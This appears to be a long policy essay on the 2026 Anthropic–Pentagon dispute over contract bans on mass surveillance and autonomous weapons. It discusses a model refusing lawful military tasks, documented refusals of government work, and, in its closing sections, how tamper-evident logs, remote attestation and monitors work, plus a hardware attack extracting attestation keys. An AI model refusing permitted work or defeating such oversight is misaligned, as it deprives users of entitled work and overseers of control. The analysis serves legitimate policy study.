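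Anthropic made a new offer to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA if the Pentagon made a legally binding promise not to use the model on unclassified commercial data about Americans. An intercepted phone call is usually more private than anything a data broker sells, but a special court oversees surveillance under FISA, while an agency can buy most data without asking a judge. The Pentagon refused, and Hegseth announced the designation at 5:14 p.m.

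The press accounts of that afternoon rely on unnamed sources, but both negotiators have said that bulk data was in dispute. According to Dataconomy, Amodei told employees in a leaked memo that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people using their AI system". The conservative magazine The New American quoted the remark in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*.

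Three days later OpenAI published its own sentence on purchased data, so the Pentagon was apparently willing to discuss some limit on such data. The difference may lie in Anthropic's wording, which named the analysis itself and would have left Brad Carson's "evil" Pentagon lawyer much less room to argue for one-off searches.

### Two uses that are lawful but cross a red line

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) also uses the example of purchased data on Americans. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main enforceable limit on how an agency may analyze such data comes from a 2018 Supreme Court decision and covers certain cell phone location records.

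Without AI, an agency could search a million messages for a dissident's name, but it would miss every message that referred to him some other way. A language model could find many of those. *All Lawful Use* on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that assigns each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Anthropic would call that mass surveillance, but a Pentagon lawyer could call it the analysis of lawfully acquired information.

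This difference in vocabulary makes the Pentagon's assurances hard to interpret. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* that the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But Astral Codex Ten argues that the government tends to reserve the term "mass surveillance" for things it does not do, and prefers milder words such as "gathering" for building large databases. Parnell may have been sincere, and his statement could be true in the government's sense of the term but still allow the loyalty score.

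The government's lawyers also help decide what is lawful. During the War on Terror, lawyers in George W. Bush's Justice Department claimed that the president had inherent power to order the bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. Congress eventually ended the program. Until then, a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have had little basis in its contract for refusing to help.

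The rules on autonomous weapons are even weaker. Astral Codex Ten identifies no act of Congress specifically about such weapons. That leaves the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which sets a loose standard of "appropriate" human judgment.

Suppose a commander approves attacks in a stretch of desert for six hours, and a model finds trucks there and attacks them without anyone looking at each one. The Pentagon could decide that the commander's approval provided enough human judgment to satisfy its directive. If the directive did forbid the operation, the Pentagon could rewrite it one day and run the operation lawfully the next. A ban in Anthropic's contract would stay in force until Anthropic agreed to change it.

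It should be clearer whether Anthropic's ban would cover the trucks. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of targets and the attack. The model does both here, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the commander was in the loop when he approved the area.

Anthropic's reasons for the two bans also differ. Amodei called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because current models are too unreliable, and wrote that such weapons may one day be critical to national defense. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

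The Decoder reported that Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, concluded that Amodei's stance was less principled than it looked because it didn't rule out weapons without human oversight. She is right that the weapons ban could lapse once the models are good enough, although Amodei also asked for oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. But that condition makes this ban easier to defend against the charge that Anthropic was imposing its morals on the army, because a manufacturer that says its product isn't yet good enough for a job is giving a customer ordinary and useful information.

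### What a named prohibition can do

An intelligence office might ask a defense contractor to build the loyalty score with Claude. If the contract allows all lawful uses, the contractor's lawyers need only decide whether the work is legal, and they may well conclude that it is. But if the contract explicitly forbids this use, they have to tell their client that the work would be a breach. This can happen without anyone at Anthropic reading a prompt. It also fits how Anthropic supplied the Pentagon, because the companies whose platforms carried Claude had themselves agreed to the usage policy.

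A breach would also give Anthropic grounds to refuse further work or leave. Anthropic couldn't switch off the copy already running, but it could decline to supply a better model, and an army that keeps using the same model will soon fall behind. The contract's wording matters when a supplier withdraws. When Microsoft cut off services to the Israeli military unit in 2025, it could point to a ban in its standard terms. If those terms had allowed every lawful use, Microsoft would first have had to argue about what the law allowed the unit to do.

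A ban defined by use also doesn't depend on where the model runs. One proposal during the talks was to keep Claude in the cloud and off the weapons, a condition that became part of OpenAI's deal. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considered this and turned it down. The Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability program is already moving computing power closer to the fighting. Anthropic reasoned that if a model chooses whom to kill, it makes no ethical difference whether the server is in Virginia or in the war zone.

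The contract's wording may decide whether a developer can use a filter. According to thezvi, both sides believed that under an "all lawful purposes" clause a developer could not legally build safeguards to refuse lawful requests, though he did not vouch for that view. If the contract named an exception, the forbidden use would be a breach, and the developer could then build a classifier to block it. If that is correct, OpenAI needs something like Anthropic's prohibition before its filter can block a lawful use.

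### The objections and Anthropic's replies

The obvious weakness is that Anthropic had no good way to find out about a breach. Amodei did not explain in his public statement how the company would learn of one. It could ask whether a breach had occurred, but even asking proved risky.

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He later said in a declaration that he meant a comment one Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. This was probably the incident described in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, where a senior official claimed that the executive had asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with its partners, apart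 from routine technical matters. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question. A developer that has only a contract will find it very hard to police how a customer uses its model if the customer treats one question as hostility.

Anthropic came closest to replying when it attacked the alternative. The court noted that Amodei, in the leaked memo, called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Even if he was right, Anthropic's own ban would be no easier to check.

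A breach is harder to hide when it needs many people, because one of them may refuse or talk to a reporter. Surveillance of a whole population used to need thousands of analysts. If a model does their reading, few potential witnesses remain, so AI makes a ban on such surveillance harder to enforce as well as more necessary.

The Pentagon also complained that the bans were vague. The senior official told Axios that both categories had considerable gray area, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a company or have Claude unexpectedly block one. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to work out how to interpret the simpler phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Anthropic's ban needs careful definition too, and neither side has published the definitions in its drafts. During the talks, Anthropic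 responded with more specific wording, such as the phrase about bulk acquired data. That phrase made the ban clearer, but by Amodei's account it was also the one the Pentagon most wanted to remove.

Michael objected more broadly that the government, not a technology company, should have the final say over how the military uses AI, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He added that the Pentagon was free to choose another contractor, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to one.

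Anthropic's offer to leave is a good answer to the charge of dictating to the military, because a company that declines one kind of work and offers to leave isn't commanding the military. The answer is less convincing if the customer has no other supplier. In February the senior official conceded to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, since the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government work.

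Amodei wrote that the surveillance practice is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, but a critic could reply that Congress should fix that, not Anthropic. The ban makes sense as a stopgap while Congress decides, and Amodei noted that members of both parties already oppose the purchases. He did not say whether Anthropic would drop the ban if Congress debated the practice and allowed it.

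## The Pentagon's case for control by the customer

The Pentagon holds that no supplier, including Anthropic, should decide which lawful missions its software may support. Hegseth made this a purchasing rule in the AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, seven weeks before the talks collapsed.

### The January memorandum

Most of the memorandum's six pages are about speed. The rule on suppliers comes near the end, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In the same paragraph he rejected models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from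 answering truthfully, so he objected to some of developers' training choices as well as their contract terms.

The rest of the memorandum helps explain Hegseth's impatience. He wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. One of his seven priority projects would build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A supplier's ban on lethal autonomous weapons could obstruct the project if humans handle too few of those steps.

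In June President Trump issued a broader policy for the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Hegseth's rule dealt with what a contract permits, but Trump's policy also deals with what a company is technically able to do, so it could affect the safety stack that OpenAI says it runs.

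### What Michael said about the contracts

At a technology conference in Washington on March 3, four days after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, Emil Michael said he had been alarmed by the terms for AI models the military was already using. According to Stone of Reuters, he said he had reviewed the terms for models in use at some of the most sensitive commands, including those responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America, and found dozens of restrictions. Under some of them, he said, "you couldn't plan an operation" that might lead to "kinetics", meaning explosions. If an operator broke the terms, he said, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation".

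Michael did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems when he did his review. He blamed contracts signed under President Biden, though the Trump administration also signed with Anthropic in July 2025, while the two bans were in force.

His speech is hard to reconcile with his memo from the day before, in which he wrote that the terms "clearly permitted" the use of Claude that Anthropic had questioned. If he meant the Maduro raid, those terms cannot have barred Claude from every operation that might involve explosions. Anthropic may have loosened its terms by then, or different commands may have worked under different terms, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the contracts.

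Michael was still describing broad restrictions on November 20. He said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant the terms for ordinary commercial customers, because he went on to talk about the weapons developers in the Pentagon's supply chain. But his description doesn't match Anthropic's position in February, when it was insisting on only the two bans.

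### Who should set limits on the use of force

Michael told the conference that the Pentagon would not let one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not Dario Amodei. In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche similarly argued that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the Pentagon, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported.

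Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but writes that it can't reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's main defense, that it had offered to leave, answers this less well than it answers Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted to seize control of operations.

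The strength of this argument for an "any lawful use" clause depends on who writes the law. For autonomous weapons, the main limit is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. In his June memorandum, Trump told Hegseth to update that directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Because an elected president ordered the update, it has a democratic authority that Anthropic's usage policy lacks. But the Pentagon is still the customer writing the rule that is supposed to limit it, while Michael was talking about rules passed by Congress.

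The Pentagon is also short of staff to put its principles into practice. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 positions as of February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was being restructured. The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, which summarizes press coverage of the October audit, adds that a council meant to coordinate this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

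Calling Anthropic's bans a "veto" was more accurate when Claude was the only model on classified networks, and it has become less accurate with each new supplier. If the government can't replace a supplier, it can try legal tools such as the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use.

If the Pentagon rests its argument on what Congress has passed, it should also stay within those laws. When Hegseth announced the designation, he ordered every company that does business with the military to stop doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded to the California court that no statute gave him that power.

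The D.C. Circuit appeals court was more deferential. In April it was reluctant to take over "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon gets AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it held that Hegseth had stayed within his authority under a different statute. This supports the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier whose conditions it dislikes, but it doesn't show that asking for conditions is illegitimate.

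Tech Policy Press asked how the administration could accept restrictions from OpenAI that it had called an attempt to "seize veto power" when Anthropic wanted them. One plausible answer is that OpenAI's published limits mostly repeat existing law, and a supplier that asks the Pentagon to obey the law isn't adding a policy of its own. But if the March sentences on purchased data are in force, they restrict something the law allows, and the Pentagon has made at least one exception to the principle that Michael announced the next day.

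### Limits in ordinary defense contracts

thezvi writes that restrictions of this kind are "entirely ordinary procedure for defense contracts" and that anyone who disagrees is misinformed or lying. He is right that the Pentagon often buys products with conditions attached. Its procurement rules have long told buyers to accept commercial software under the license that the seller offers the public, unless the license conflicts with procurement law or doesn't meet the user's needs.

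But a typical software license protects the seller's income and secrets by limiting how many people may use the program and forbidding them to copy or reverse-engineer it. A mapping program's license might allow 500 users, but it would be strange for it to restrict which villages they may look at. Anthropic's ban on surveillance is closer to the restriction on villages, and the exception for the user's needs gives the Pentagon a respectable reason to reject the ban.

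The operating limits that manufacturers set for their equipment are a better precedent for Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons. A helicopter's manual gives a maximum weight because the maker has tested the aircraft and knows when it becomes dangerous. Amodei similarly argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose targets alone. But the comparison also helps the Pentagon, because a commander who must get wounded soldiers out of a valley can overload the helicopter and answer for it afterwards, without breaching a contract with the manufacturer. The Pentagon could reasonably ask Anthropic to give its warning in the same form, as advice that a commander may override.

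Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes tensions in late 2025 between the Pentagon and AI developers generally, not just Anthropic, over intellectual property and who determines the scope of use.

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, objects to settling such matters in contracts at all. Her paper *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Her criticism applies to both sides, neither of which went through Congress. Anthropic tried to make surveillance policy in a contract, and Hegseth's standard clause makes policy too, by settling in advance that nothing beyond existing law will limit the military's use of AI.

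### A model that might refuse

Michael's warning about a model that stops mid-operation applies regardless of who has the right to set limits. A soldier will stop trusting a radio that fails one time in ten, even if the manufacturer had excellent reasons for each failure.

Anthropic, however, had no means of blocking requests or shutting down Claude Gov, so a breach of contract did not directly affect the software. Only the model's refusals could have interrupted an officer, and those depend on how the model interprets a request. Because the model cannot look up the contract, it might refuse something the terms allow or help with something they forbid.

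Suppose an officer planning a hostage rescue asks a model which guards to eliminate first. A model trained to avoid helping with murder might decline. The officer could rephrase the request or try another model, but either would delay the planning by minutes. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't fix this weakness of trained refusals unless the developer also retrains the model. The "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed OpenAI contract document would have addressed it much more directly.

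The government's lawyers also worried about refusals that nobody had found yet. In May Sharon Swingle of the Justice Department told the appeals court that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. That addresses the separate fear of sabotage during use, but not the fear that the model already contains an unexpected refusal. A better answer is the testing before each new model goes into use, which includes prompts that imitate real tasks. But testers can try only a sample of possible prompts, and Hegseth's 30-day target leaves them little time to learn how each new model behaves.

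No public evidence shows that Claude ever blocked a military operation. The California court's record contains no such case, although the government had strong reason to present one. Anthropic's head of public sector declared that, apart from the negotiations over restrictions, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the operation that one of its executives had asked about.

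The documented refusals came from the commercial model that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court gave weight to refusals of government tasks even though Anthropic had later resolved them. A refusal on a secret mission might never become public, so the court record can't rule one out. But the BBC's sources said that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Commanders are unlikely to have kept using it through seven months of war if it had often failed them.

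Anthropic also argued from reliability. A model that attacks the wrong truck is also unreliable, and the operator would notice a refusal immediately but might discover that mistake too late. Hegseth's willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed suggests that he worried more about missing capabilities than about such errors.

### Different rules from different suppliers

The Pentagon has another reason to want one standard clause, although its officials have said less about it. A joint task force might use one company's model to sort intelligence, another's to plan flights and a third's to draft orders. If the companies ban different things, a plan that the first company's terms allow may violate the second's. Staff officers would need to know three usage policies as well as the laws of war. Trump's June memorandum makes this problem more pressing because it calls for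 exchanges through which agencies share AI models for common missions.

Militaries do cope with such differences. In Afghanistan, many NATO governments restricted where and how their troops could fight. Commanders complained bitterly about these national caveats but could plan around them because they knew them beforehand. A short list of written bans would be a similar nuisance. Unwritten differences are harder to plan around, and a standard contract clause won't remove them, since two companies can sign identical contracts and still deliver models that refuse different requests.

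The Pentagon doesn't seem to have achieved uniform terms anyway. OpenAI has published conditions that go beyond an "any lawful use" clause, and Google accepted different ones.

### How the Pentagon changed what it buys

The Pentagon's most effective response was to stop depending on one company. Michael told a podcast in March that the Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic had come as a shock. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Michael, both Palantir and the Pentagon took Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid as a possible threat to their access. A second supplier protects against that threat regardless of what the contracts allow. Hegseth's January memorandum also calls for modular systems in which the military can replace one company's component with another's.

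The change went quickly for office work. GenAI.mil is open to about three million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), and it had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Google's Gemini was its main model at the time. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform on the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

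Removing Claude from classified work took longer. Hegseth had set a six-month limit, which ran out in late August. On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". People familiar with the matter said that Claude had been in use until the week before, and that Palantir's Maven system still contained it. In September Michael had said that Maven moved off Claude months earlier. Both accounts could be true if some Maven users switched long before others, but his version made the change sound easier than it was. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such models are "not just plug and play".

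On CNBC in November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for its supply chain. This statement is narrower than the one in October and may leave room for other work. According to press reports that the California court cited, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, started using Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity in April.

On November 18, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon won't have to take Claude back. The California court, which ruled for Anthropic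 on most of its claims, called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

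## The case for checks by outsiders

Under OpenAI's plan, the developer judges whether the customer has respected the limits, and under the Pentagon's, the customer judges itself. Some critics trust neither the developer nor the customer to make that judgment.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies were gaining power over decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". She was referring to both the guardrails on a military's use of a model and the model's targeting recommendations. Emil Michael also complained about companies dictating policy, but Khlaaf doesn't conclude that the military should be free to use models without limits. She also criticized the phrase "minimal refusal rates", which she thought probably meant few safeguards or none.

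Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, supported the surveillance clauses that the company added to its Pentagon contract in March. But he wrote that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies", according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. He wanted democratic processes to close the remaining gaps before intelligence agencies got access.

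The anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten urge employees, journalists and lawmakers to ask for the full contract and have a lawyer read it. They would also ask what OpenAI can do if it believes a use is unlawful and the Pentagon disagrees. The contract would show what the Pentagon promised, but someone would still have to check whether it complied.

### What an outside check needs

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a military agency used a hosted model to identify Americans who attended a protest. She needs a security clearance, because the requests are on a classified network. She also needs a log that neither the agency nor the developer can secretly change. The agency could delete the search if it held the only copy, and could say that the developer made the search up if the developer held it.

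The inspector also needs a written definition of the forbidden use. Astral Codex Ten explains that the government uses "collecting" only to mean searching a database, and a Director of National Intelligence once denied under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. An inspector who accepted that definition would have found nothing wrong.

Some limits are much easier to check than others. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" so that human operators have time to think before an AI weapon attacks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. An inspector could verify a five-second delay from the times in a log, but could not verify "appropriate" human judgment that way. Even a verified delay would not show that the operator had used the time to think about the attack.

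Finally, she needs the power to act on what she finds, or at least to report it to someone who has that power.

### Who could do the checking now

The Pentagon's inspector general comes closest to having all of this. The office employs investigators with security clearances, has a legal right to the department's records, and can subpoena documents and testimony from contractors. It could therefore compare the Pentagon's logs with OpenAI's. Its job also includes asking the kind of question that Michael held against Anthropic.

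An inspector general can only recommend changes or refer a possible crime to prosecutors. The secretary of defense can also stop an investigation that touches on intelligence or operational plans, though Congress must then be told. Inspectors general also lack job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in one night. And if a contract allows every lawful use, the inspector general can investigate only whether a use was lawful. If the contract also banned specific uses, the office could investigate violations of those bans too.

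Congressional committees have more power. They can subpoena contracts and witnesses, and Congress can refuse to fund a program. The law also requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed. But in practice the majority party controls the subpoenas, so Senator Warren, a minority member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, could only write Hegseth a letter about the eight classified agreements. If officials defy a subpoena, the committee usually depends on the Justice Department or a slow lawsuit to enforce it.

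A committee can also know about a problem but be unable to tell the public. When the intelligence director gave his misleading answer in 2013, Ron Wyden, the senator who had asked the question, already knew the classified facts but could not correct the record in public. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that showed the answer was misleading.

Courts can issue binding orders, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. People who suspect secret surveillance usually can't prove that it affected them. Astral Codex Ten notes that courts have broadly refused to let such cases proceed where the president claims inherent power over foreign intelligence, so the executive branch's own view of the law has stood. The FISA court reviews secret applications, but agencies don't file them for data they buy. A developer could sue over its own contract if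 it had evidence of a breach, but it may never get that evidence from a classified network.

Lawsuits do produce evidence, however. Most of what outsiders know about Claude Gov comes from sworn declarations in Anthropic's case. The Intercept's public-records lawsuit had less reassuring results. The Intercept requested only final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft, but the Pentagon disowned the document containing the phrase about refusals. An official promised a full account of the error and then stopped responding.

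No independent auditor has a general legal right to inspect how the Pentagon uses commercial models on classified networks. A contract or a statute would have to grant that right. Microsoft's 2025 investigation shows the limits of an auditor hired only by the developer, because the law firm Microsoft hired never saw the customer's files. Nonprofit research centers such as those run by RAND and MITRE already have cleared staff and handle secret material, so they could probably do the work. But the Pentagon pays for much of what they do, so an audit contract would need to keep it from cutting their funding over an unwelcome finding.

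The inspector general seems the best starting point, provided the office also reports to a committee willing to use its powers. A new auditor would take longer to set up and would need most of the same access.

### Proving which software ran

An inspector reading a log has to know that it is complete and that the safeguards were running. Two existing techniques can help.

Before deployment, the developer calculates a fingerprint of the model and another of the classifier. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters computed from a file. If anyone changes even one number in the classifier, its fingerprint changes completely. The developer gives the approved fingerprints to the inspector.

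Remote attestation, which OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali suggested, lets an inspector check what software a server has loaded. When the server starts, security hardware inside it computes fingerprints of the software as it loads. The inspector sends the server a random number, and the hardware returns the number together with the fingerprints, signed with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprints match the approved ones, the inspector knows the server loaded the approved software.

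The server then adds an entry to the log for each request. Each entry records the time, the versions of the model and classifier, the classifier's score, and fingerprints of the request and answer. It also includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, so the entries form a chain. The server regularly sends the latest fingerprint to the developer, the Pentagon and the inspector, for example every hour. If an official later deletes entry 5,000, the fingerprints of all later entries will no longer match the copies that the others hold. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that changes are still possible but can be detected.

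Researchers have built parts of such a system. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge ran safety tests on an open model inside sealed hardware. Their design lets users confirm that the model answering them is the one that passed the tests. It also keeps the model and the test questions secret from parties that don't trust each other, which would be useful to a developer and an army.

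The hardware is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys, including some attestation keys, from servers with recent Intel and AMD chips. On a classified network, the government or its cloud contractor has that access, so the inspector would also need seals, cameras or surprise visits.

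Even with secure hardware, the log would miss a protest search that analysts ran on another company's model.

A log also can't show what people did with an answer. Suppose an officer asks for every vehicle that stopped at a certain farm last week. The list might help find a kidnapped aid worker or serve as a list of targets. The log entries would be the same in both cases, including the model and classifier version. To find out which happened, the inspector would have to read the mission orders and question the officer, whom the log would identify.

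### Secrecy and delay

The Pentagon has good reason to worry about who reads these logs. A record of what intelligence analysts ask would be valuable to a foreign spy, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Tamper-evident logs reduce this risk because the text can stay on the classified network while outsiders hold only cryptographic fingerprints of it. But the public then has to trust the few cleared people who can read the text. Congress already accepts a similar arrangement for intelligence budgets. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a classified spending schedule that has the legal status of public law.

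The harder objection is that outside checks are slow. President Bush's warrantless surveillance program began in October 2001, and the public learned of it from The New York Times in December 2005. The inspectors general of five agencies published their unclassified review in July 2009. Congress did not end the bulk collection of phone records until 2015. An inspector who took that long over an AI system would be reviewing a model nobody used anymore, and even a review the next morning would come too late to save the people killed in a mistaken air strike.

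A filter that recognizes the request has a clear advantage over an inspector in such cases. Outside checks work mainly by deterring people and stopping a practice from continuing. They could become faster, though, because an inspector with a complete log could have a language model read it, just as an agency can have one read a million messages.

The history of intelligence oversight supports the skeptics on speed and candor, but it doesn't show that oversight is useless. Astral Codex Ten notes that inspectors general have repeatedly identified abuses of data that agencies gathered "incidentally" while looking for foreigners. They found the abuses by reading records, which is a reason to make sure AI systems keep records.

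### What Congress has proposed

Congress took up the question soon after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. By March 11 Senator Adam Schiff was drafting a bill, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act the same month. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) lists three forbidden uses of AI: nuclear launch, domestic mass surveillance, and killing with autonomous weapons without enough human control. In June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a wider bill that would also forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).

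These bills limit what the government does, while other laws regulate AI developers. California's SB 53, for example, which became law in 2025, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A developer could comply with it fully even if a customer used its model for mass surveillance.

The main legislation for limiting the government is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defense policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's AI text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted.

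Section 1647 of the draft, as printed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would bar the Pentagon from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, to monitor people in the United States unlawfully, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban on monitoring applies "regardless of the origin of the data", but it exempts anything done "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Buying data on people is mostly legal, so the exemption would probably cover most monitoring that uses purchased data.

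A later subsection may weaken the ban further by limiting the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. The ban might then not cover a model that searches location records for protesters. A lawyer could argue that the ban still applies because a prohibition isn't a "requirement", but Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence. The Arms Control Association also found the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

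The section requires more for weapons. Systems would have to record target data, their own reasoning and the operator's actions, so that someone could review an attack afterwards. Operators could report problems without fear of reprisal, and a central repository would collect incidents and near misses. However, many of these duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The bill also divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels, but defines them by how much harm a failure could do, not by how much a human must decide.

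Almost all the checking would stay inside the Pentagon. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, or another official chosen by Hegseth would verify each system before the military could field it. The Pentagon's operational testing office would also examine the systems, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress would get an annual report. Section 1647 doesn't require tamper-evident records or give any outside auditor the right to read them.

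The House passed its own version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, with a program for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on July 14 over the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Staff began merging the two versions in September anyway, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) forecast no floor votes before December. Lawmakers were still fighting over the bill's provisions on Israel on December 5, as Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported, and the AI text could still change or disappear.

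A separate intelligence bill has passed only its Senate committee. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Kelly's office, says the bill would require a report to Congress on newly considered uses of AI, require a review of how AI is used in targeting, and protect whistleblowers' right to take complaints to Congress. The whistleblower provision may prove the most useful, because an analyst can see what happens to the model's answers, which no log records.

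Congress could learn more even if neither bill passes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Legal 500 reports that they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon's contracting. Their committee chairs can then pursue subpoenas for the classified agreements that Warren could only ask about in a letter. The Pentagon may resist, and members may have to read the agreements in a secure room.

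## What the developer can see once the customer is using the model

If members of Congress get to read the classified agreements, they will learn what the Pentagon promised, but not how it has used the models. The developers may not know either. Anthropic could not see the requests the Pentagon sent to Claude Gov, and OpenAI has not shown that it can see much more.

### The scores that Anthropic could not read

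The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its order of August 27, 2026, treated it as undisputed that Claude Gov's monitor could only record risk scores and that Anthropic could not read those scores. The court also treated it as undisputed that the usage policy bound the Pentagon only by contract.

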